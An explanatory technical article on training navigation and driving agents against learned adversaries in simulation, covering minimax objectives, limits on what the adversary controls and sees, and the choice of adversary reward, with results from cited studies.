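# Training navigation agents against a learned adversary that tries to cause collisions

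## How training against an adversary differs from ordinary training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers use it to teach robots and vehicles to navigate, mostly in simulation, where crashes do no damage. However, a simulated robot spends nearly all its practice on ordinary situations rather than dangerous ones. Adversarial training adds a second learning program, the adversary, and rewards it when the first one crashes or fails. The first program, the protagonist, must still reach its goal while the adversary learns its weaknesses.

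### One robot crossing a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room to a marked spot without hitting anything. The *state* is the full description of the situation at one instant: the position and speed of the robot, the furniture and anything else that moves. The robot cannot access most of the state. It acts on an *observation*, the part of the state that its sensors supply. Long, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots of this kind. Each robot's observation consisted of its last three laser scans (512 distances per scan, covering the half-circle ahead out to 4 metres), the distance and direction of its goal, and its current velocity.

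An *action* is what the robot does next, in this case moving at a chosen forward speed and turning rate. Long and colleagues ruled out reversing because the scanner did not cover the area behind the robot. The robot receives a *reward* after each action. Theirs was 15 for arriving and −15 for a collision, with small rewards for progress towards the goal and small penalties for sharp turns. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Theirs was a neural network with four hidden layers that put out an average speed and turning rate, and the robot drew its actual command at random from around that average.

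Training means running many episodes and shifting the network's parameters in whatever direction raises the return. Written out, the ordinary objective is to find the policy π with the largest value of

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over everything random: starting positions, sensor noise, the movements of other traffic. One assumption sits underneath. The transition function, the rule that produces the next state from the current state and action, stays the same throughout training. People and carts may move about the room, but their habits do not change in response to what the robot learns. As Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, other agents can enter this model only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

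### Why a rare danger drops out of the average

Suppose that in one episode in 1,000 a cart shoots out from behind a cabinet. A robot that takes the shortest path past the cabinet hits the cart, while one that slows down and swings wide avoids it and arrives. Suppose also that the reward is still 15 for arrival and −15 for a crash, with the smaller terms ignored, and that caution lowers it by 0.1 in every episode because the detour takes time.

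Arriving instead of crashing raises an episode's reward by 30. At one encounter per 1,000 episodes, caution therefore gains an average of 0.001 × 30 = 0.03 per episode, which is less than the 0.1 it loses. The policy with the highest expected return takes the shortest line and accepts the occasional crash. If that crash is unacceptable, the fault is in the reward, which penalizes crashes too lightly, and not in the learning algorithm.

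Raising the crash penalty to −150 makes caution worthwhile, because avoiding a crash is then worth 165, or an average of 0.165 per episode. But the agent can learn this only from the episodes it runs. In a batch of 100 episodes, there is roughly a 90% chance that the cart never appears, and in every such batch caution only lowers the reward.

Liu and Feng (2024) describe this second problem in general terms in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Most training methods estimate a gradient, the direction in which to shift the network's parameters, by averaging over a batch of data. If only a share ρ of the data carries any information about the danger, the variance of this estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that counts only the informative data. This result relies on an independence assumption that holds approximately at the start of training. When ρ is one in a million,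 noise almost completely hides the signal. The problem gets worse as the vehicle becomes safer, because it meets fewer dangerous events to learn from. An earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), puts the average distance between fatal crashes at about 100 million miles for a vehicle as safe as a human driver.

If an adversary drives the cart and causes the encounter in half the episodes, avoiding the crash is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 per episode, while caution still reduces the reward by 0.1. This solves both problems, because the danger now has a large effect on the average and appears often in the data. A far lower rate would also be enough, since caution breaks even once the cart appears in one episode in 300.

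| Expected return per episode | Cart in 1 episode in 1,000 | Cart in half the episodes | Cart in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest line | 14.97 | 0 | −15 |
| Cautious | 14.90 | 14.90 | 14.90 |

The first column also shows that when the cart appears at its natural rate, the cautious robot does worse than the reckless one, by an average of 0.07 per episode.

### Two learners in one game

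The minimax objective turns this into a general rule. Write ν for the adversary's policy and J(π, ν) for the protagonist's expected return when the two meet. Training then looks for

max over π of ( min over ν of J(π, ν) ).

The minimax method scores each policy the protagonist might adopt by its return against the adversary that lowers that return most, then picks the policy with the best score. In the table, this means comparing policies only on the last column, where caution scores 14.9 against −15. The choice depends on what the designer allows the adversary to do rather than on the natural frequency of one in 1,000, so a minimax policy is only as sensible as the set of actions the designer allows.

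*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective for road driving. Its adversary is a generator that gives nearby vehicles in a traffic scene more dangerous trajectories, while the driving policy learns to cope with them.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) models the two learners as players in a *Markov game*. At each step, both agents observe the state and choose an action, and the simulator computes the next state from the two actions together. The protagonist receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes the game zero-sum. In the room, the robot and the cart each choose a speed and a turning rate, and if they collide, the robot gets −15 and the cart gets 15.

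If either agent is frozen, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the frozen opponent is part of the environment, so standard algorithms can train each side. But neither agent stays frozen for good, so the protagonist is always adapting to an environment that is about to change. The game can also require a partly random policy, which a fixed environment does not. This was true of the simple two-player game that Littman used as a demonstration. It might also be true in the room, because the cart could learn to wait on the left for a robot that always swerves left.

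Pinto and colleagues cite results showing that, in the idealised game, the maximum of the minimum equals the minimum of the maximum. It therefore makes no difference which side commits first, and one equilibrium value describes both players' best play. Training neural networks by gradient steps is not guaranteed to reach that value.

The adversary's strength greatly affects training. Pinto and colleagues observe that ordinary training is the special case in which the adversary has zero strength, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from finishing the task. If the cart can run down a stationary robot, every policy ends up with a return near −15, so the return no longer distinguishes good driving from bad. Mei and colleagues warn that an unconstrained generator tends towards such unavoidable collisions, and that the driving policy then becomes excessively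 cautious instead of learning to evade.

### The price in ordinary conditions

The policy that performs best with no adversary present (nominal performance) need not be the one that performs best in the worst case. Xu and Mannor gave an early formal treatment of this tradeoff in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006). They noted that planning only for the worst case may produce a policy that is mediocre under every condition. They proposed maximising a weighted sum of nominal and worst-case performance and computing the best policy for every possible weight, so that the decision-maker can see the whole tradeoff curve before choosing a point on it. In their example of a machine that costs more to run as it wears out, moving from the policy with the lowest nominal cost to the one with the lowest worst-case cost raised the nominal cost from about 16.8 to 18.8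 and cut the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7.

The same weighing works for the robot and the cart. Caution is already the better policy when the last column of the table has a weight of just 0.25% and the first column has the other 99.75%. So a designer can protect against a rare crash without assuming that the world is always hostile.

With neural networks, the loss of return in undisturbed conditions can be much larger than 0.07 in 15. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and minimax training on four simulated walking and running bodies. In all four cases, minimax training lowered the undisturbed return, by between 32% and 72%, and raised the return under the worst attack tested. For the four-legged body, Ant, ordinary training scored 5,381 undisturbed and −3,107 under the worst attack,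 while minimax training scored 1,709 and 1,648.

Li and colleagues' adversary falsified the agent's sensor readings rather than physically obstructing it, so the percentages do not apply to collisions. Their explanation for the performance loss is more useful. In their setting, the adversary may make only changes that leave the best action the same, so a single policy is optimal both with and without the attack. In principle, then, robustness need not reduce ordinary performance. They attribute the loss to the training process, because a very strong adversary creates places where the gradient vanishes and learning stalls at a robust but poor policy.

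The cart, by contrast, loses 0.1 whenever caution keeps it away, and better training cannot recover that loss. A real navigation policy presumably loses some performance to caution and some to stalled learning, and only the loss from stalled learning is worth trying to eliminate. Adversarial training does not always cause a loss. Pinto and colleagues found that, on four simulated bodies subjected to disturbing forces, it improved the average return even with the adversary absent.

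### What a learning adversary adds to obstacles, noise and tests

A designer can make a fixed obstacle course as hard as they like, but the course doesn't change as the robot learns. If a cart always comes from behind the left-hand cabinet, the robot can do well by memorising the cabinet. Pinto and colleagues rejected a fixed adversary because the protagonist, the agent being trained, could overfit to its particular actions in the same way. An adversary that keeps learning moves the cart once the robot has learned to avoid it.

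Random noise provides variety and takes little compute, but it isn't directed at causing collisions. Random pushes on the cart will occasionally have the timing that causes one, but there are so many possible disturbances that the robot learns nothing from most of them. Domain randomisation, which varies the training conditions at random, is a systematic version of this approach and a serious alternative to adversarial training. It improves average performance across the varied conditions, whereas a minimax method focuses on performance in the worst of them.

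A tester can be as good at finding failures as a training adversary, and may even be the same program. But the protagonist's policy stays frozen while the tester searches, so testing produces a list of failures or a score without improving the protagonist's driving.

### From robust control to cars that seek collisions

Control engineers treated disturbances as an opponent's moves well before anyone applied the idea to learned policies. In H-infinity control, a branch of robust control, the engineer designs a controller to keep some error small under an unknown disturbance, and judges it by the largest possible ratio of error to disturbance. An inaccurate model of the machine has the same effect as a disturbance, but it doesn't behave like random noise. If the real pendulum is heavier than the modelled one, for example, the error depends systematically on how the pendulum moves. Designing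 for the worst case is a way to guard against such errors when their pattern is unknown.

Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper whose journal version appeared in 2005, brought this into reinforcement learning. They start from the H-infinity game, in which the controller minimises, and a "disturber" maximises, the total over time of

(size of the error)² − γ²(size of the disturbance)².

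Here γ sets how robust the controller has to be and is not a discount factor. The second term penalizes the disturber for the force it uses, so it cannot win simply by pushing harder. Morimoto and Doya replaced the error with a reward and had the program learn the value of each state, which it could use to calculate the best action and the worst disturbance.

Morimoto and Doya tested their robust controller on a simulated pendulum that it had to swing upright. Both it and a standard controller learned the task with a 1-kilogram weight and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When they tripled the weight and raised the coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and the standard one failed. In the original conditions, though, the standard controller needed fewer swings. This early result suggests a trade-off between robustness and performance in the training conditions, but one pendulum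 is limited evidence.

Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to neural-network policies and called it robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). *Taming the Adversary* (2026) returns to the H-infinity ratio because, unless disturbances are penalized, the adversary can worsen the agent's performance without limit by enlarging them, and learning becomes unstable. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) notes that traditional robust control aims for stability regardless of reward, whereas robust reinforcement learning aims to keep the return high.

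The opponent in these methods is a modelling device, since forces such as friction are not directed at anyone. Another car, however, can be driven to cause a collision, and Behzadan and Munir (2018) trained one to do so in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*. They describe three possible goals, which are to hit the vehicle under test, to manoeuvre it into hitting something else, or to exploit its avoidance reflexes to push it off its intended path. Their experiment, in the racing simulator TORCS, covered the first. The attacking car earned a reward of 200 for a collision and lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target.

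Behzadan and Munir tested their attacker against two drivers, one that used a policy learned by reinforcement learning and one that planned ahead with a model of the car. Against the planner, the attacker needed about 470 episodes to settle on a strategy and then took an average of 22.44 simulated seconds to cause a collision over 100 runs. Against the learned driver, it needed about 890 episodes and 51.31 seconds. Behzadan and Munir conclude that the learned driver resists direct collisions better. But the attacker's best return was also higher against the learned driver (15,400 versus 13,900), which they interpret as weaker robustness. Tests of two drivers in one simulator are not enough to show which measure to trust.

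Behzadan and Munir built their attacker to test two drivers, neither of which learned from being hit. They suggested that future work investigate training the attacker and the collision-avoidance policy together as a possible defence.

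## Deciding what the adversary controls, sees and is forbidden

The protagonist practises avoiding only the failures that its adversary can cause, so the designer has to decide what the adversary can do before training starts. Behzadan and Munir let their adversary drive a car without restrictions. Other designers have let the adversary control a pedestrian, push the robot or change a sensor's readings, and most of them also limit how it may do so.

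### What the adversary controls

The adversary of Pinto and colleagues pushed on the protagonist's own body. The pushes stood in for differences between a simulator and a real machine, such as a wrong mass or friction coefficient. There is some evidence that this works. In *Taming the Adversary*, a controller trained against an adversary that could apply only forces still had the lowest cost of all the compared methods in 8 of 9 mass settings on a cart balancing two linked poles. The advantage was less clear with a single pole. But a push cannot represent a danger that the robot could have seen coming. Because a push has no position and does not approach the robot, the robot learns to recover its balance but doesn't learn to keep its distance.

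An adversary can also tamper with the protagonist's commands, so that a steering angle of α becomes α + ε. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) expect training against such an adversary to make a policy tolerant of imprecise control, but not directly of changes in its surroundings. One reason, given in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), is that an adversary that works only through the protagonist's actions can imitate only a restricted class of altered systems. Changing the steering command can imitate a misaligned wheel, for example, but no change to a wheeled robot's motor commands can imitate a shove from the side.

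The obvious thing for an adversary to control when it is trying to cause collisions is another moving body. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) describes an adversary that sends a pedestrian across the road to hit the vehicle. The vehicle may avoid most of these collisions, and the remaining crashes show where it misjudges other people's movements. This adversary can't cause worn brakes or false sensor readings.

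One pedestrian cannot box a car in, but a generator can do so by rewriting the trajectories of several surrounding vehicles, as in the work of Mei and colleagues. If a generator fixes the trajectories before the episode starts, the traffic cannot react to what the car does. When the car brakes early, for example, the other vehicles still head for where it would have been. An adversary that acts at every step can adjust to the braking.

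The adversary may instead falsify what the protagonist observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) sets out the usual model, in which the protagonist acts on the false observation but the environment evolves from the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) gives the example of a noisy GPS reading, which doesn't change the car's actual location. This kind of adversary can represent sensor noise, dirty lenses and deliberate spoofing, but it can't make other traffic behave in new ways. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes changes to the environment's dynamics as a more realistic risk than false observations or altered actions.

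Training against one kind of adversary doesn't necessarily help against another. Erdem and Üre (2025), cited by Schott and colleagues, found that agents trained against a single kind remained vulnerable to an adversary that divided its attacks between the agent's sensors and its actions.

### What the adversary sees

A simulator has to compute the full state anyway, so showing it to the adversary takes no extra work. Designers often do this while giving the protagonist only what its sensors would supply. Similarly, in the general model of Schott and colleagues, the adversary's choice depends on both the true state and the observation, while the protagonist's depends on the observation alone.

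The two agents receive different observations because they have different purposes. The protagonist must eventually work outside the simulator, with a laser scanner or radar. The adversary is used only in the simulator, to find the worst case. If it cannot tell how fast the robot is moving, it will miss some of the timings that cause a crash, and the robot will look safer than it is.

Some designers also show the adversary the protagonist's internal state. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) compared adversaries that had this access with adversaries that saw only the environment, and found that those with access could do more damage, both early in training and at the end. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), by contrast, the adversary receives the same information as the lander.

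Letting the adversary see more than the robot does can make a situation unsolvable for the robot. The scanner on Long and colleagues' robot covered only the half-circle ahead. If an adversary driving a cart always knows which way the robot is facing, it can come from behind every time. A policy that acts on the scans alone gets no warning and can't avoid the crash, though a driver who saw everything might.

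Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, varied the kind of adversary and what it could see in a very small experiment. Their agent crossed a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It lost 1 point per step, gained 100 for arriving and lost 100 for a collision. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps. Two adversaries patrolled a fixed route of three or five cells near the goal. A third learned by trial and error, earning 100 points for each collision. The collision rates below were measured at the end of 2,000 episodes and averaged over 50 runs.

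| Adversary | Neither side sees the other | Agent sees neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol of 5 cells | 20% | 0% (± 0) |
| Patrol of 3 cells | 40% | 7% (± 0) |
| Learning, without observations | 86% | 41% (± 15) |
| Learning, with observations | not applicable | 39% (± 35) |

The learning adversary caused the most collisions in both conditions. Giving the agent sight nearly eliminated its collisions with the patrols but only halved those with the learning adversary. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the learning adversary started in the same corner as the agent while the patrols stayed near the goal. That starting position may account for some of the learning adversary's extra collisions.

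Giving the learning adversary a view of its own neighbouring cells changed its average collision rate by only 2 percentage points, far less than the spread, which grew from 15 to 35 points. If those spread figures describe variation between runs, some sighted adversaries must have ended below 20% and others above 50%. The sighted adversary also earned fewer points over the whole of training, 45,625 against 76,557, or roughly 456 collisions instead of 766. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues attribute the small effect to the agent's own sight, which still let it dodge. This adversary saw only the adjacent cells, so the result is weak evidence about what access to the full state would do.

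### Keeping every collision preventable

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, object to unrestricted attackers such as Behzadan and Munir's. Behzadan and Munir's attacking car came up from behind at high speed, so the target could hardly avoid it, and the attacker would have been at fault on a real road. Such a crash doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness in the target's driving.

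Kuutti and colleagues put the adversary in front instead. Two cars drive along a straight simulated highway, and the follower tries to stay two seconds behind. The adversary controls only the lead car's acceleration, between −6 and +2 metres per second squared, and must keep the car within a set range of speeds. Its reward at each step is 1 divided by the headway, capped at 100. The headway is the gap in metres divided by the follower's speed, so the adversary earns 0.5 per step at the intended two seconds and 5 at a fifth of a second.

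The follower can always avoid a collision if it drives properly. At 30 metres per second, a two-second gap is 60 metres. If the lead car brakes as hard as the rules allow, down to 12 metres per second, and the follower brakes equally hard but one second later, the gap shrinks by 18 metres, to 42 metres.

The adversary still caused many crashes. One follower, trained to imitate the simulator's built-in driver, never collided in 10 hours of hand-designed tests. With the lead car limited to between 17 and 30 metres per second, the adversary made this follower crash an average of 487 times in 2,500 episodes. Lowering the minimum speed to 12 metres per second raised the average to 800. The follower's flaw was that it accelerated to close the gap whenever the headway exceeded two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking.

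A second follower, trained by reinforcement learning, had no collisions in either speed range. This is good evidence that the limits still allowed safe driving. However, each adversary trained against its own target, so the two followers did not face identical attacks.

In the follow-up, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, retrained the vulnerable follower against the lead car, which kept to the range of 12 to 30 metres per second. ARC stands for adversarially robust control. The follower has no reward of its own. The adversary learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing, and the follower adjusts its own network to increase that same number. A second term penalizes the follower for departing from what the original policy would have done:

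follower's loss = −(adversary's loss) + λ × |new action − original action|

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Kuutti and colleagues then froze the follower and trained five fresh attackers against it from scratch, for 2,500 episodes each. They also tested it behind ordinary traffic.

| Follower | Collisions with fresh attackers, per 2,500 episodes | Average headway in ordinary traffic | Collisions in ordinary traffic |
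|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 800 | 1.99 s | 0 |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty term | 0 | 21.08 s | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 2,490 | 3.30 s | 55 |
| One learning adversary | 1,150 | 2.02 s | 0 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | 1.99 s | 0 |

The best version cut the collision rate from 32% of episodes to about 3%, with no loss in ordinary driving. The follower with no collisions had learned to stay an average of 585 metres behind the car in front, which is safe but useless. The follower retrained against one learning adversary became more vulnerable to new attackers than it had been before retraining. The lead car obeyed the same limits in every row, so keeping collisions preventable is not enough to make training succeed.

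A low collision count was equally misleading in the grid world. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues tried a rule that made the agent skip its preferred move whenever that move led into the adversary. Collisions fell to zero, but the agent's return averaged about −100 per episode, the score for wandering until time runs out. Evaluations therefore need to track arrivals and headways as well as collisions.

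Hand-picked limits suit a single lead car on a straight road, but at a busy junction no simple range of speeds guarantees that the protagonist can escape. *FREA* (2024) instead guides the adversarial vehicles to keep the protagonist inside the *largest feasible region*, the set of states from which some driving policy could still avoid a collision. *SaFeR* (2026) finds this region by scoring each state on the worst safety violation that would follow under the best possible driving.

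The best possible driving is hard to observe, though. The simulated car usually follows one fixed policy while the designer collects data, so the estimated region leaves out situations that policy would fail but a better one would survive. Those may be the most useful situations to practise. The designer can instead train the generator to avoid unsolvable scenes, or keep it close to the patterns of recorded traffic.

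If the limits on movement are too loose, the collision rate stays high however long the protagonist trains, and replays show it being rammed from behind or while standing still. If they are too tight, the adversary finds nothing to exploit. A count of zero collisions could therefore mean that the protagonist is safe or that the adversary is too restricted to cause one. To find out which, Kuutti and colleagues loosened the limits. When the lead car could drive at any speed from 12 to 35 metres per second, the second follower's count rose from zero to two per run.

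Collision counts also depend on how well the adversary learns. Raising the adversary's maximum speed from 30 to 35 lowered the first follower's collisions from 800 to 644, even though the adversary could have kept to the old limit. The count fell because the adversary had more options to search and searched them less well, not because the follower had become safer.

### How hard the adversary may strike

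An adversary that applies forces or falsifies sensor readings needs a limit on how large those forces or changes can be. Without one, an adversary that falsifies readings can replace any observation with any other, so the protagonist can learn nothing from its sensors. The usual sign that a limit on forces is too loose is that the disturbances keep growing while the protagonist's return stops improving. An excessive disturbance can also damage real hardware. During debugging for *LiRA* (2024), one tipped the robot over and damaged its frame.

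A single limit on the adversary's strength may also not suit every location. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. A robot can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance makes crossing the bridge virtually impossible. The robot should learn to take another route if there is one, but if the bridge is the only way, the adversary has to be weaker there. In the paper's grid-world demonstration, an agent that planned for the worst case under a generous limit avoided the path to the goal altogether.

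A limit that is too tight is harder to notice, because training goes well. The protagonist copes with everything it meets and fails only when a tester tries something stronger. Schott and colleagues trained a simulated running body against false sensor readings of a constant size, and repeated this for several sizes. Each policy was robust to the size it had trained on, but that robustness carried over poorly to much larger or much smaller ones. A designer therefore cannot assume that training against a strong adversary also covers weaker disturbances.

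Limits can also apply to how fast the adversary changes its disturbance. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* lets the adversary change it only in small steps, which rules out unrealistic jumps.

### How often the adversary may strike

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also limits the number of attacks. It argues that real driving is dangerous only at a few moments, and that a car trained under constant interference learns the wrong behaviour. Its method, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains a car to turn left across oncoming traffic at a simulated junction. An episode lasts up to 30 steps, and the adversary may attack in at most five of them.

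The adversary in CARRL falsifies the car's readings of its own motion and of the six nearest vehicles. At each step it sees the true readings, the acceleration the car is about to choose and the number of attacks it has left. It decides whether to attack and, if so, which acceleration the car should choose instead. A search procedure then looks for a small change to the readings that brings the car's choice as close as possible to that acceleration. The adversary earns reward only for safety failures such as collisions, while the car's reward combines speed and safety.

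Wei and colleagues compared CARRL with six other methods, three of which appear below. PPO is a standard learning algorithm with no adversary. SAC_Lag is another standard algorithm with a safety constraint added. DARRL trains against false readings that can come at any time. The figures show collision rates in per cent and their spread across training runs.

| Largest change to any reading | PPO | SAC_Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
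|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3.7 ± 6.4 | 18.3 ± 7.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| 0.03 | 82.2 ± 0.3 | 31.8 ± 10.4 | 51.8 ± 15.0 | 3.7 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 ± 0.6 | 50.5 ± 7.2 | 57.8 ± 24.0 | 4.4 ± 0.3 |
| 0.07 | 90.0 ± 0.0 | 61.3 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 14.3 | 38.7 ± 0.3 |

CARRL's lead is large, but it was the only method trained against this kind of attacker. Its protection drops sharply between 0.05 and 0.07. The protection also makes the car slower when there is no attack. The CARRL car then averaged 10.98 metres per second and the PPO car 12.97, although both completed every turn.

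To test the effect of limiting attack frequency, Wei and colleagues removed the limit and trained a second version against an adversary that could attack at every step. This version drove too aggressively and crashed more often than CARRL, even without attacks. They attribute this to too little undisturbed driving in training, which kept it from learning stable normal behavior. When attacks come too often, the protagonist typically gets worse at the ordinary task.

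CARRL had a 26.83% lower collision rate than the second version under continuous attack, even though the second version had trained for such attacks and CARRL had not. CARRL's success rate was also 6.5% lower, so more of its episodes must have ended with the car neither crashing nor getting through the junction.

*Keep on Going* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a humanoid robot. Attacking the robot at every moment made its movements too conservative and worsened its performance under mild disturbances, while attacking only when it was vulnerable avoided this.

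If attacks are too infrequent, they create the same problem as the rare cart. Five strikes in 30 steps make up at most a sixth of the data, so the protagonist can score well while learning almost nothing from them. Training then looks smooth, but the protagonist's behaviour under attack barely improves. Wei and colleagues address this by storing the attacked steps separately and drawing half of every training batch from that store. The adversary can then strike rarely in the simulation and still strongly influence what the car learns.

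## Choosing what the adversary is rewarded for

The adversary's reward determines which of its allowed moves it learns to make. Designers have mainly used four rewards: the negative of the protagonist's reward, a bonus for each collision, a mixed reward that adds a cooperative term to a hostile one, and the protagonist's *regret*. Regret is the best return that any policy could achieve in a situation minus the return the protagonist actually gets.

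### Four rewards applied to three moves

Suppose the cart in the room can cross slowly in front of the robot, cut in late, or ram it in a way that no driving could avoid. As before, a prompt arrival is worth 15 and a crash −15. The robot already handles the slow crossing and gets 14 of a possible 15. Evading the late cut-in takes enough braking and swerving to lower the best possible return to 10. The robot averages −5 there because it still crashes in three out of five attempts. If the cart rams the robot, every policy gets −15.

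The table shows the reward the adversary would receive for each move. The collision bonus is 10 per crash. The mixed rewards add a bonus for restraint to the zero-sum reward, where restraint here means any move except ramming.

| Move | Protagonist's return now | Best possible return | Zero-sum | Collision bonus | Mixed, bonus of 12 | Mixed, bonus of 3 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
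| Slow crossing | 14 | 15 | −14 | 0 | −2 | −11 | 1 |
| Late cut-in | −5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 8 | 15 |
| Unavoidable ramming | −15 | −15 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The late cut-in is the most useful move to practise against, since the robot could gain 15 points there. But ramming earns the adversary the most under both the zero-sum reward and the collision bonus, because they depend only on how badly the robot does. Regret measures how much better the robot could have done, so it gives the adversary 15 for the cut-in and nothing for ramming.

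Before any bonus, the adversary gets 10 more for ramming than for the cut-in. A mixed reward therefore needs a bonus above 10 to make the adversary cut in, so 12 is enough and 3 is not. But a bonus of 12 stops working once the robot masters the cut-in. The robot then gets 10, so the adversary gets −10 + 12 = 2 for cutting in and does better by ramming. A bonus above 25 would prevent this, but the adversary would then keep cutting in on a robot that had nothing left to learn from it. With regret as the reward, the adversary gets 0 for the mastered cut-in and 1 for the slow crossing, so it moves on to the one situation where the robot can still improve.

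The disadvantage of regret is that, unlike the other rewards, it requires the designer to know the best possible return, which the simulator does not record.

If the cart parks across a doorway, the robot neither arrives nor crashes. The adversary gains from this under the zero-sum reward but not under the collision bonus. ADV-0, a method for simulated road traffic, uses the protagonist's whole return as its target, so it covers such failures.

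### Zero-sum and mixed rewards for a lone car

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) compares zero-sum and mixed rewards on a simulated car. The car drives alone on a straight three-lane road, starting in the centre lane at 10 metres per second with a randomly chosen target lane. Each episode lasts up to 10 seconds, or 200 steps.

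The adversary in this experiment is a disturbance, not another vehicle. At each step it alters the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their limits (0.6 metres per second squared and 4 degrees). The road has nothing on it to hit, so a "collision" in this paper means leaving the road.

The car earns reward for speed and for staying near the middle of its target lane, and loses some for hard steering or acceleration. Leaving the road costs it 5 and ends the episode. If r₁ is the car's reward at a given step, the adversary's mixed reward is

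r₂ = −r₁ + 3 (if the acceleration disturbance is below its maximum) + 3 (if the steering disturbance is below its maximum).

Ma and colleagues chose the value 3 after trying several. They expected the mixed reward to adjust the difficulty automatically. Early in training, the car drives badly under weak and strong disturbances alike, so the adversary loses little by using weak ones and collects the bonus. As the car improves, weak disturbances no longer make it drive badly, and using a strong one becomes worth losing the bonus.

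Ma and colleagues saw zero-sum training fail in three ways:

- The protagonist became too conservative and drove poorly.
- It failed early in training and never recovered, settling at a low level of performance.
- The adversary applied the maximum disturbance all the time, which made it predictable. The protagonist overfitted to that and coped poorly with other disturbances.

Five policies were trained. The baseline learned without disturbance. Two used RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues, one with the zero-sum reward and one with the mixed reward. The other two used the same two rewards with neural fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour.

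Each policy then drove 500 simulated test episodes under several conditions. One test applied random disturbances from a heavy-tailed distribution, and another used a new attacker trained against the frozen protagonist. A third limited how fast the steering could change, to imitate the response of a real test car, and a fourth varied the distance between the axles.

The mixed reward with fictitious self-play did best overall. The car trained this way never left the road under the heavy-tailed disturbances or against the fresh attacker. The baseline was nearly as safe under the heavy-tailed disturbances, but its performance fell quickly as the fresh attacker learned. In the steering and axle tests, the best policy left the road less often than the baseline but had a slightly lower return.

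The other three adversarial policies generally did worse than the baseline in both return and safety. Ma and colleagues think the adversary became too strong for the protagonist to recover from. The three included one policy with the mixed reward but no fictitious self-play and one with fictitious self-play but no mixed reward, so neither was sufficient alone.

The winning policy may also have done well partly because the size of the bonus gave the adversary little reason to make it fail. The car can earn at most about 3.5 per step, while an adversary that holds back on both controls collects 6, so it nets at least 2.5 on every such step, however well the car drives. Forcing the car off the road earns the adversary 5 once but ends the episode, and with it all further bonuses. With more than a few steps left, the adversary does better by keeping the car on the road.

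### Paying for collisions

Giving the adversary a bonus for collisions seems the natural choice when the goal is to teach collision avoidance. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) compared this with giving it no reward for collisions. Their framework, MAD-ARL, puts three cars at a T-junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two protagonists try to drive straight across while an adversary turns left. All three steer from camera images.

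Sharif and Marijan trained two versions of the adversary. Both earned rewards for progress, for speed and, in small amounts, for driving off the road or out of lane. One also earned a reward of 5 for collisions. Each adversary trained for 101 episodes against a frozen protagonist. The researchers then froze the adversary and retrained the two protagonists alongside it for 306 episodes.

The table gives the rate of collisions with other cars, from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 test episodes. Both protagonists had a rate of 0 before any adversary joined them.

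| Adversary's reward | Car 1, before retraining | Car 1, after | Car 2, before retraining | Car 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and off-road driving | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Off-road driving only | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

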